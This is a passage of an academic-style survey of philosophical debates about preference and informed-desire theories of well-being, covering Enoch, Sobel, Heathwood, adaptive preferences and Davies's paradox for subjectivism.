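Shemmer's version conflicts with common intuitions about some cases. In another of his examples, a man goes to see the latest Bond film, which is a good action film. He has a terrible time because watching it makes him want something subtler, and he would have loved the drama showing next door. Most people would say that the drama would have been better for him. But nothing the adviser could have told him beforehand would have justified giving up a good action film, so Shemmer's version can't support that judgment. It has the same problem with the pineapple that Sobel would love but has never tasted. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either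 the theory or our intuitions about such cases.

An obvious answer is that the man wanted to enjoy his evening, and the adviser knew the drama was the way to do it. Shemmer rejects this because he thinks a desire theory should explain what pleasure is and so can't take it for granted. A defender who explains pleasure differently could reasonably disagree. Without that answer, Shemmer's version mostly corrects mistakes about how to get what one wants, which the simplest theory already does.

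### Improving a watch

Even if philosophers could describe a fully informed self, we would need a reason to let her wishes settle what is good for us. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues that subjectivists don't have one.

Sobel sets out Enoch's main example. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. Now suppose the watch's reading determined the time. Repairs would be pointless, because "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

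Enoch thinks the same is true of preferences. If what is good for a person doesn't depend on her preferences, we have an excellent reason to ask what she would want with better information, but her informed preferences then only indicate her interests, as Hausman and McPherson believe. If her preferences make things good for her, it is unclear what would be wrong with the ones she has. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly treats "because" as essential to the subjectivist's claim that things are good for a person because her informed self would want them. A well-informed adviser might want something for a person because the adviser recognises that it is valuable anyway, and an objective-list theorist could agree with that.

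Subjectivists could reply that they idealise because this gives the right answers. Enoch doesn't think that is enough, since many different theories could give the right answers, and a good theory should also explain why those answers are right. Subjectivists could also reply that people already idealise in everyday life, since we often try to imagine vividly what we want before we trust a desire. Enoch thinks this habit shows only that most people believe in independent facts about value and are trying to get them right.

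Enoch concedes that his arguments don't work against subjectivists who think ordinary ideas about value are confused and offer their theory as an improvement on them. Sobel points out that several of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, are in this group.

### The ice-cream test

In a 2009 paper, Sobel tries to supply the missing reason. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils whichever comes first. They can also run the test double-blind so that nobody steers the result. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, without assuming that one of them was already her favourite whatever she thought of it.

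Sobel thinks that informed preferences work the same way. As with the watch, there is an independent fact to get right, but here the fact is what the option would be like. The option is still good because the person wants it. A desire based on a false idea of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something other than that option. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, which is not possible. People often describe such mistakes by saying that they didn't "really" want what they got.

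He adds that idealisers would be foolish to rig their theory in this way just to confirm their existing opinions, since it is so hard to find out what a fully informed person would want and simpler methods would do.

This is a good answer to Enoch's claim that idealising must presuppose independent facts about a person's good. But it justifies giving the ideal version only an accurate picture of the options, not the flawless reasoning or perfect calm it is also supposed to have. Sobel also says that his reason loses force to the extent that an idealisation can't provide a perfect forecast, and he argued in an earlier paper that nobody could have one for every life. His defence works best for choices like which ice cream to eat, where a person can try both options and remain much the same.

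A different worry is that the information in the test may only help the taster get what she wanted all along, a flavour she would enjoy. In that case we don't need to idealise her final preferences. Sobel discusses a proposal like this by the philosopher Donald Hubin, who counts only actual desires for things for their own sake and treats disappointment with something as a sign that the person never desired it in that way. Sobel admits that this might give answers as good as his own. Enoch, however, thinks that Hubin must also explain why only some of a person's desires count. If Enoch is right, his challenge also applies to the simplest theory, which ignores instrumental preferences.

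Final preferences can depend on mistaken beliefs. Egonsson (2006), in *Hypotetiska preferenser*, imagines a listener who finds a piece of music beautiful only as long as he believes that Schubert wrote it. When he learns that a cheap computer program composed it, he no longer finds it beautiful. He was never interested in the piece merely as a means of hearing Schubert, and he has listened to it closely, so he isn't just refusing to give it a chance. It is unclear whether his earlier desire rested on a false picture of the music, since he was wrong about who wrote it but right about how it sounds. Sobel would need to specify whether a composer's identity is part of what listening is really like.

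Philosophers who explain value through people's responses usually count only some of those responses, and Enoch argues in his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that they still haven't justified doing so. An opponent of Sobel could grant that informed desires fit their objects better and still ask why that gives them the power to make things good. Sobel could reply that a subjectivist has to count desires of some kind, and that it would be odder to prefer desires based on a false picture of their objects.

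Dorsey thinks that both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealising people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, quotes other work in which Dorsey says that people should be "sovereign" over their own good. This suggests a reason for idealising that has little to do with the ice cream example. If a person's authority is what makes things good for her, we need to know which of her attitudes express that authority. The hypnotised man's wish to give away his savings may not express it, even if he understands exactly what giving them away would be like. On this approach, we would ask whether his wish fits the rest of what he values, and extra information would matter only where it helped to answer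 that question.

### Goods that leave people cold

Many philosophers are subjectivists because they accept the resonance requirement, which rules out goods that would leave a person entirely cold. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Enoch argues that this motive for subjectivism favours actual desires, because the good in question is the actual person's.

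However, Railton himself requires only that a person's good would attract him "at least if he were rational and aware". Sobel defends this qualification by arguing that butter pecan ice cream already suits someone who would love it, so he need not feel alienated from it. Visitors to a new town ask the locals where to eat, and don't see the wishes they form as a result as threats to their identity. Sobel adds that actual desires can be alien too, as when someone has a craving he wishes he could be rid of.

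So an idealised adviser's wishes can meet the resonance requirement, as they do for the visitor, who would enjoy butter pecan as he is. They fail to meet it when the adviser's enthusiasm depends on abilities that the actual person lacks and won't acquire. The blunt woman, for example, would get nothing from the tender friendships that her adviser values.

van der Deijl (2022), in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?*, argues that theories based on actual desires have a similar problem. He describes a schoolboy called Ben who loves computer games and has no wish to study, go to college or lead what looks to him like a boring adult life. If he works hard, he will later come to want that life and will have it, and his desires over the years will be better satisfied than if he keeps playing. Studying is therefore best for him on a desire theory, though it leaves him cold now.

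Whether this breaks the requirement depends on when a thing must attract a person. Van der Deijl's narrow version requires only that it attract her at the time it benefits her. Ben's career meets this version because he will like it once he has it. The broad version requires that it also attract her when she is deciding what to do, and Ben's career does not attract him then.

Van der Deijl concludes that the broad version is too demanding, while the narrow one does little to prevent alienation. In his example, an extremely reliable fortune-teller warns Sophie that her happy new relationship will become a miserable marriage, and that she would do much better to go back to her former boyfriend. Sophie finds the idea of going back extremely unattractive, but on the narrow version it can still be best for her because she would come to like it. Van der Deijl also argues that hedonism satisfies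 the narrow version, since pleasant feelings are attractive, as feelings, to the person who has them. The requirement therefore gives subjectivists no advantage over hedonists.

Alwood reaches a similar conclusion by separating four ideas about a person's good that philosophers conflate. Something good for a person might have to suit her, not be alien to her, not leave her emotionally indifferent, or have her own authority behind it. He thinks every theory must allow some alienation. In his example, John believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets something ordinary that he wanted, he insists that it did not benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that John is wrong and alienated from his own good.

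Alwood prefers the requirement that a good must not leave the person emotionally cold, which he takes to mean that she must have some good feeling about it. Railton's adviser doesn't guarantee this. The adviser might want something for a woman, and she might even feel somewhat drawn to it as a result, yet feel nothing pleasant when she gets it. The simplest theory doesn't guarantee it either, because it counts desires that come true without the person finding out. But Alwood's requirement implies that a novelist who dies before anybody reads her book gains nothing from its later success, and it conflicts with the usual reason for refusing to plug into Nozick's experience machine.

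Sarch (2010) doubts the resonance requirement, the claim that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for her. He examines five arguments Rosati gave for it and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, subjectivists lose one of their main arguments, and an adviser could be correct about our interests even if we did not care about the adviser's wishes for us.

### An adviser who would rather you were bored

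Egonsson describes a case where the conflict between actual and informed preferences is hard to avoid. Your daughter loves hard rock and wants a hard rock record for her birthday. You believe she would get deeper pleasure from classical music if she gave it a chance, but you know she won't. If her interests are whatever she would want for herself with full information, you should buy her a Schubert record, even though she would be disappointed and never play it.

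Egonsson notes that the problem remains even if we use information only to discard preferences. You would then have no reason to buy the Schubert, but you would also be ignoring a wish she actually has because she wouldn't have it if she were fully informed.

Asking the informed self for advice, rather than copying what she would choose for herself, is supposed to prevent such results. The philosopher Michael Smith illustrates the difference with a man who has just been humiliated in a squash match and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he tried this while angry, he might lose control, so his calm self would advise him to smile and leave the court quickly.

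Egonsson agrees that this may be right about squash, but he thinks it can fail with the record. The daughter's informed self has heard the finest music with perfectly trained ears, and she might prefer that her ordinary self hear no music at all rather than enjoy something so inferior. Egonsson admits that most people keep some affection for the songs of their youth, but he has also heard people say that they would rather be bored than entertained by bad television. If the daughter has some of this attitude, full information need not remove it, and her informed self may want you to ignore her birthday wish. Egonsson objects that this result is elitist, especially since the daughter may not care at all what her informed self thinks.

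Nothing in the idea of full information makes an adviser kind. Shemmer imagines one who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his ordinary self. We wouldn't conclude that hard work is good for the ordinary self, only that the adviser has a perverse wish to see him suffer. The natural remedy is to require the adviser to be benevolent. But to be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for him, so the definition becomes:

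X is good for A if and only if A+, wanting whatever is good for A, would want X for A

This is true but doesn't show what is good for A. Shemmer considers a more limited correction, in which the adviser starts from what he wants for himself and removes whatever his ordinary self would not enjoy, such as expensive wine. Shemmer thinks this is circular too, because a desire theory is supposed to explain pleasure. As with the Bond film, that objection doesn't apply to someone with a separate account of pleasure. But that person is using enjoyment to correct the adviser, and might do better to say that enjoyment is what makes the wine or the record good.

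Railton's formula contains another possible remedy. The adviser considers what to want if he were to take his ordinary self's place, so his own future is at stake and he doesn't need to be kind. That would discourage the adviser who wants somebody else to do the hard work. It doesn't help with the people who would rather be bored than watch bad television, since they apply this standard to themselves. It also doesn't exclude an adviser who would willingly suffer for a cause. We could ask him to consider only what he wants for his own sake, but if that means wanting what would benefit him, the account is circular again.

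The circularity is much less of a problem for a parent choosing a record than for a definition of welfare. You could ask a kind music teacher who knows your daughter well, and the teacher would probably tell you to buy the hard rock record and perhaps take her to a concert in the spring. You don't need a theory of welfare to recognise that the teacher is kind. But you would be using the teacher's advice as evidence of what is good for your daughter, which is how Hausman and McPherson think preferences should be used.

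## Preferences that are lasting, competent and informed but still seem not to benefit

A competent adult can want something for decades, know everything relevant about it, and still seem no better off for getting it. If such a person really is no better off, short-lived desires, incapacity and false beliefs don't explain every case in which preferences and interests differ. There may be a fourth reason, or perhaps only some preferences are relevant to welfare. Such cases might even be a reason to give up preference theories of welfare altogether.

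### Preferences shaped by closed options

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in the Indian state of Kerala who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, and saw no point in getting upset about what she couldn't change. Nussbaum discusses her as an example of adaptive preferences, which people come to hold because better options are closed to them.

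On the simplest preference theory, a woman who doesn't want higher pay suffers no frustration when her employer withholds it. But it would be perverse to conclude that the discrimination did her no harm. (Silence is weak evidence of a preference, and Jayamma might gladly have taken equal pay if anyone had offered it. The case is a problem for the theory only if she had really stopped wanting more.)

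Adapting one's preferences to the available options need not be a mistake. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have, are fully rational and worth pursuing. Ordinary people seem to agree. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attributed such preferences to her and tended to see them as rational, free and reflective of who she was. But accepting a bad situation can be sensible and still leave a person badly off.

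Many subjectivists would replace Jayamma's preferences with those she would have formed under better conditions. Stéphane Lemaire's *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* argues that this is a mistake. Lemaire holds that her actual attitudes count, but that a theory based on them can still explain why her well-being shouldn't be limited to satisfying them.

Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, shows how such an explanation could work. He defends the strict version of the actual-preference view, on which the would-be barrister's career is good for her now. He adds that a person's present wants can benefit her less than other wants she could acquire, though we also have to consider the downsides of changing them.

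Some invented figures show how this applies to someone in Jayamma's position:

| | Satisfied | Frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts her pay, and the kiln stays as it is | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| She wants more, and the kiln treats women fairly | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| She wants more, and the kiln stays as it is | 20 | 40 | −20 |

The first two rows show that discrimination leaves her 30 worse off, although she has no wish for higher pay that it could frustrate. The last row shows why adapting can be best for her while nothing else changes, and why someone who taught her to be dissatisfied and then left might harm her.

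One objection is that this explanation depends on her adapted wants being few or weak. If the owner of the kiln could make her as enthusiastic about carrying bricks for low pay as she would have been about the fairer life, her total would be 45 in both lives, and the theory would imply that the discrimination did not make her worse off. Lemaire could reply that the owner still treats her unjustly, even if she is happy. He could also say that low pay usually frustrates wants that nobody adapts away completely, such as wanting medicine for a sick child. These replies deal with nearly every real case. They won't satisfy someone who thinks that even the enthusiastic worker has lost something, but that person probably already believes that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

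Adaptive preferences seem to provide a fourth reason for the gap, though they work differently from the other three. The hypnotised man will be worse off if he gets what he wants, whereas Jayamma may be right that accepting her job was her best option. Her preference is good evidence of how her options compare, but we can infer little from her contentment about how well off she is.

### Giving up one's own good

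Robert Adams raised a different objection, which Heathwood (2019) quotes and accepts as important in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* People can knowingly do what is worse for themselves for the sake of someone else or an ideal. A woman might prefer to tell the truth because she loves truthfulness, even if she knows that doing so will harm her greatly and help nobody. If her interests are whatever she prefers, she hasn't sacrificed anything by telling the truth.

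Adding up preferences within a life solves some of these cases. Suppose you can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by turning it onto the track where you are standing, and you do. You get the outcome you most prefer, but you lose everything you would have gone on to want and get.

Heathwood therefore offers a case in which the person survives. You and a friend both crave the last slice of a pizza. You say that you couldn't eat another thing, and your friend takes it. You crave the slice all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. This was a small selfless act, yet you got what you preferred and continued to prefer.

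Some philosophers would exclude preferences about other people when working out what is in a person's interests, and others would exclude preferences that come from the person's ideals. Both proposals exclude too much, because a fan who longs for her team to win benefits when it does, although the match isn't about her, and someone who cares deeply about an ideal can be worse off when it fails.

Heathwood's own answer is that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so anything she does voluntarily is something she wanted to do. In the other sense, she wants only things that genuinely attract her and that she views with some enthusiasm. Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country after a morning's work. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies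 on him, and he goes to visit with a sinking heart. He wanted the visit more than the walk only in the behavioural sense, because the visit didn't attract him at all.

Only genuine attraction matters to welfare, according to Heathwood. Suppose the slice attracts you with a strength of 6, and the thought of your friend enjoying it attracts you with a strength of 2:

eating it: 6 − 2 = 4

giving it away: 2 − 6 = −4

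You act against your own interests when you give it away, as Adams would expect. But now suppose you would also feel ashamed of taking the slice, and so have a real aversion of strength 5 to having done so:

eating it: 6 − 2 − 5 = −1

giving it away: 2 + 5 − 6 = 1

Generosity is now in your interests, and Heathwood thinks this is the right result for someone whose feelings match her values.

The distinction also helps explain the case of a man who is giving up smoking. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he always wants even more not to smoke, and he doesn't. If we go by his choices, he had an excellent month, because he always got what he most wanted. But he would say it was dreadful. On Heathwood's view he is right, because smoking attracted him and abstaining did not. The benefit of abstaining comes only later, so if an unrelated illness kills him at the end of the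 month, he would have been better off smoking.

Counting only attractions also resolves a conflict between two earlier proposals. Parfit wanted to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, so that a joyless addiction would not benefit anyone. But his proposal seems to imply that the hero on the trolley track acted in his own interests. Adding up all preferences gives the right answer about the hero but counts each of the addict's injections as a benefit. Adding up only attractions gives the right answer about both.

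A drawback for economists is that choices no longer reveal what is good for people, as with Jill's glass of water.

Heathwood's view allows people to sacrifice themselves for something they love, though it may seem to rule this out. Consider a doctor who leaves a comfortable practice to work in an epidemic and finds the work thrilling. If she catches the disease and dies, she loses all the later satisfactions she would have had, so the theory can count this as a sacrifice. If she comes home healthy and glad she went, she may not have lost anything, though we might still admire her for the risk she took.

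Self-sacrifice is a reason to limit which preferences count. The person who gives away the pizza isn't making a mistake. Hausman would say her choice fails his third condition, because she wasn't trying to promote her own well-being.

### Things that a person never finds out

A similar limit helps with some preferences about remote possibilities. Heathwood borrows a case from Fred Feldman in which Lois takes some children to see a dinosaur skeleton. She overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. Judged by what she would choose or pay, her wish not to be eaten is one of the strongest she has all day, and it comes true. But her day is no better than it would have been if she hadn't overheard the remark. Heathwood's explanation is that she feels nothing about it either way, because she knows she is in no danger.

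This won't work for Parfit's stranger on the train, since Parfit sympathises with the stranger and finds the thought of his recovery attractive. Lukas (2010) offers odder examples in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*. He wants people in the 29th century to flourish, the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. Most philosophers think it absurd that any of this could make his life go better, but Lukas accepts that it would.

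Lukas's main reason is that people do seem to suffer harms they never discover. In Joel Feinberg's example, Judy spends thirty years building an institution. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. In Thomas Nagel's example, a businessman happily believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they all despise him. A theory on which preferences can be frustrated without the person knowing easily explains why these lives went badly. He thinks this makes it worth accepting the benefit from Napoleon's taste in colours.

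Two restrictions discussed earlier avoid this problem. One counts only preferences about a person's own life. The other, which Heathwood favours, counts a preference as satisfied only if the person believes she is getting what she wants.

| | All preferences count | Only those about her own life count | Belief is what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger recovers; Parfit never hears of it | Benefit | No effect | No effect |
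| Judy's disgrace, which she never discovers | Harm | Harm | No effect |
| Businessman, who never learns the truth | Harm | Harm | No effect |
| Fan sees her team win | Benefit | No effect | Benefit |

The middle column fits most people's judgements best. Its only odd result is about the fan, and a defender could say that she benefits from the happy afternoon she also wanted. But it is also the hardest column to define, as Overvold's attempt showed. Unless someone can say which preferences are about a person's own life, a preference theorist has to accept either Lukas's conclusion or the view that the businessman has nothing to complain of. Heathwood and Lukas each accept one of these, but someone who can accept neither has a good reason to give up preference theories.

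### Counting grass

Rawls imagines a man whose only wish is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is good at it, never tires of it and knows what else he could be doing. Many people think his life would go better if he wanted something more worthwhile and got that instead.

Heathwood asks what is wrong with counting grass. The man does it for its own sake, so it isn't a poor means to something else. It is morally neutral, but so are collecting stamps and climbing rocks, which few people would call pointless. It seems to lack excellence. Heathwood agrees that a life can be better or worse in this respect, but thinks excellence is a separate measure from welfare, as virtue and dignity are. The grass-counter's life is therefore worse in one way without being worse for him, and making him stop would probably harm him.

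This reply needs independent support, because a preference theorist could use it to dismiss almost any objection. Heathwood finds support in another of Feldman's cases, a terrorist who wants above all to make children suffer, and who succeeds. People are outraged partly because such a horrible man is doing so well. If his cruelty in itself made his life bad for him, there would be less injustice to resent.

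That is a good argument for separating welfare from virtue, but excellence seems closer to welfare. Parents who learned that their baby would spend his life counting blades of grass would probably be sad, and they might say they were sad for him. Heathwood answers that we want the people we love to achieve worthwhile things as well as to be well off. The dispute then depends on whether the parents want achievement for their son's sake or value it apart from any benefit to him, and people's intuitions about this differ.

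How the grass-counter feels about his work also matters. Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though nothing about doing so appeals to him. Heathwood denies that this man benefits from turning on radios, and would presumably say the same of someone who counted grass without finding it appealing. If the grass-counter loves his work, Heathwood's conclusion that he is doing well seems at least as plausible as the opposite. Someone who cannot believe that conclusion should reject preference theories rather than look for a hidden flaw in the man's preference.

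### Wanting to be badly off

Richard Kraut gives the example of a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he decides to punish himself with an arduous, boring and insignificant job. He gets one and is miserable, as he expected and intended.

This is awkward for the informed-preference view, because the man isn't misinformed. An ideal adviser who shared his guilt might recommend the same job. The actual-preference view does better. As Heathwood points out, being bored involves wanting to be doing something else, so the job frustrates the man's wishes all day long. Suppose these frustrations add up to 14 each day, and that his wish to be badly off has a strength of 6:

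6 − 14 = −8

He benefits somewhat from getting his wish, but the job is bad for him overall, just as drinking from the polluted river was bad for the thirsty man.

Kraut anticipated another answer, that in the ordinary sense the man doesn't want to punish himself. He thought desire theorists couldn't use it, because their theories count whatever people voluntarily seek. Heathwood's distinction allows them to use it. If the job doesn't appeal to the man and he takes it only because he thinks he deserves it, his wish is merely behavioural and doesn't count towards his well-being. On either answer, his case adds no new reason why preferences and interests can differ, because he, like the person who gives up the pizza, isn't pursuing his own good.

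But the first answer leads to a paradox if his wish to be badly off is strong enough. In Heathwood's version, a man has two frustrated desires, each of strength 3, and a desire of strength 10 that his welfare be negative:

if that desire is satisfied: 10 − 6 = 4, so his welfare is positive and the desire is not satisfied

if it is not satisfied: −10 − 6 = −16, so his welfare is negative and the desire is satisfied

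Heathwood replies that everyone has to deal with paradoxes like this. If a man wants his desires, weighted by strength, to be more frustrated than satisfied, the same contradiction can arise without assuming any theory of welfare. A solution to that paradox should also solve this one.

### Davies's paradox

Some subjectivists seemed to have a better answer. They base welfare on a person's judgements about what is good for her. *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* (Kelley, 2021) attributes this view to Dale Dorsey, who requires the judgements to be coherent. It is incoherent to judge that it is good for you that your life is going badly for you, so that judgement doesn't count and no paradox arises.

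Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, constructs a case that this requirement doesn't exclude. Over his life, Pythagoras has judged many things to be good for him. Exactly nine of these judgements have been satisfied, and the frustrated ones balance them, so his welfare is zero. He also makes one further judgement, which Davies calls Ten, that he is better off if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good are satisfied.

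- If Ten is satisfied, the total rises to ten. That isn't fewer than ten, so Ten is not satisfied.
- If Ten is not satisfied, the total stays at nine. That is fewer than ten, so Ten is satisfied.

Since everything else balances, the theory can't determine whether his life went well, badly or neither. The same problem arises if we replace his judgements with desires or preferences.

Dorsey might say that Ten is incoherent after all. He discusses someone who thinks it good for her to eat Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French food. Child's recipes are French, so she has to give up one of these judgements. Davies thinks Pythagoras hasn't contradicted himself and is just unlucky, like a customer who wants two cakes and can afford only one. If just eight of his other judgements had been satisfied, Ten could have been satisfied too.

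Dorsey also counts only judgements that would survive full consideration. This condition would exclude Ten if Pythagoras avoided the number because he thought it brought bad luck. But Davies imagines that this childhood superstition has become a settled conviction that ten should be avoided for its own sake, and that Pythagoras would keep this conviction even if he learned that the number doesn't bring bad luck.

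A subjectivist could exclude any judgement that can't in fact be satisfied together with the person's others. Davies objects that this makes hard choices too easy. Under this rule, someone who values becoming a chef and values becoming an accountant, but can't do both, would lose nothing by giving one up. A narrower rule could exclude judgements only where they lead to paradox, but Davies thinks it would need some justification besides avoiding the paradox.

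Perhaps a subjectivist should accept that there is no answer to how well Pythagoras's life went. Cases like his must be very rare, and they give us no reason to doubt that other people benefit from getting what they want. But the paradox slightly favours rival theories. A hedonist will be just as puzzled about whether Ten is satisfied, but can still add up Pythagoras's pleasures and pains.
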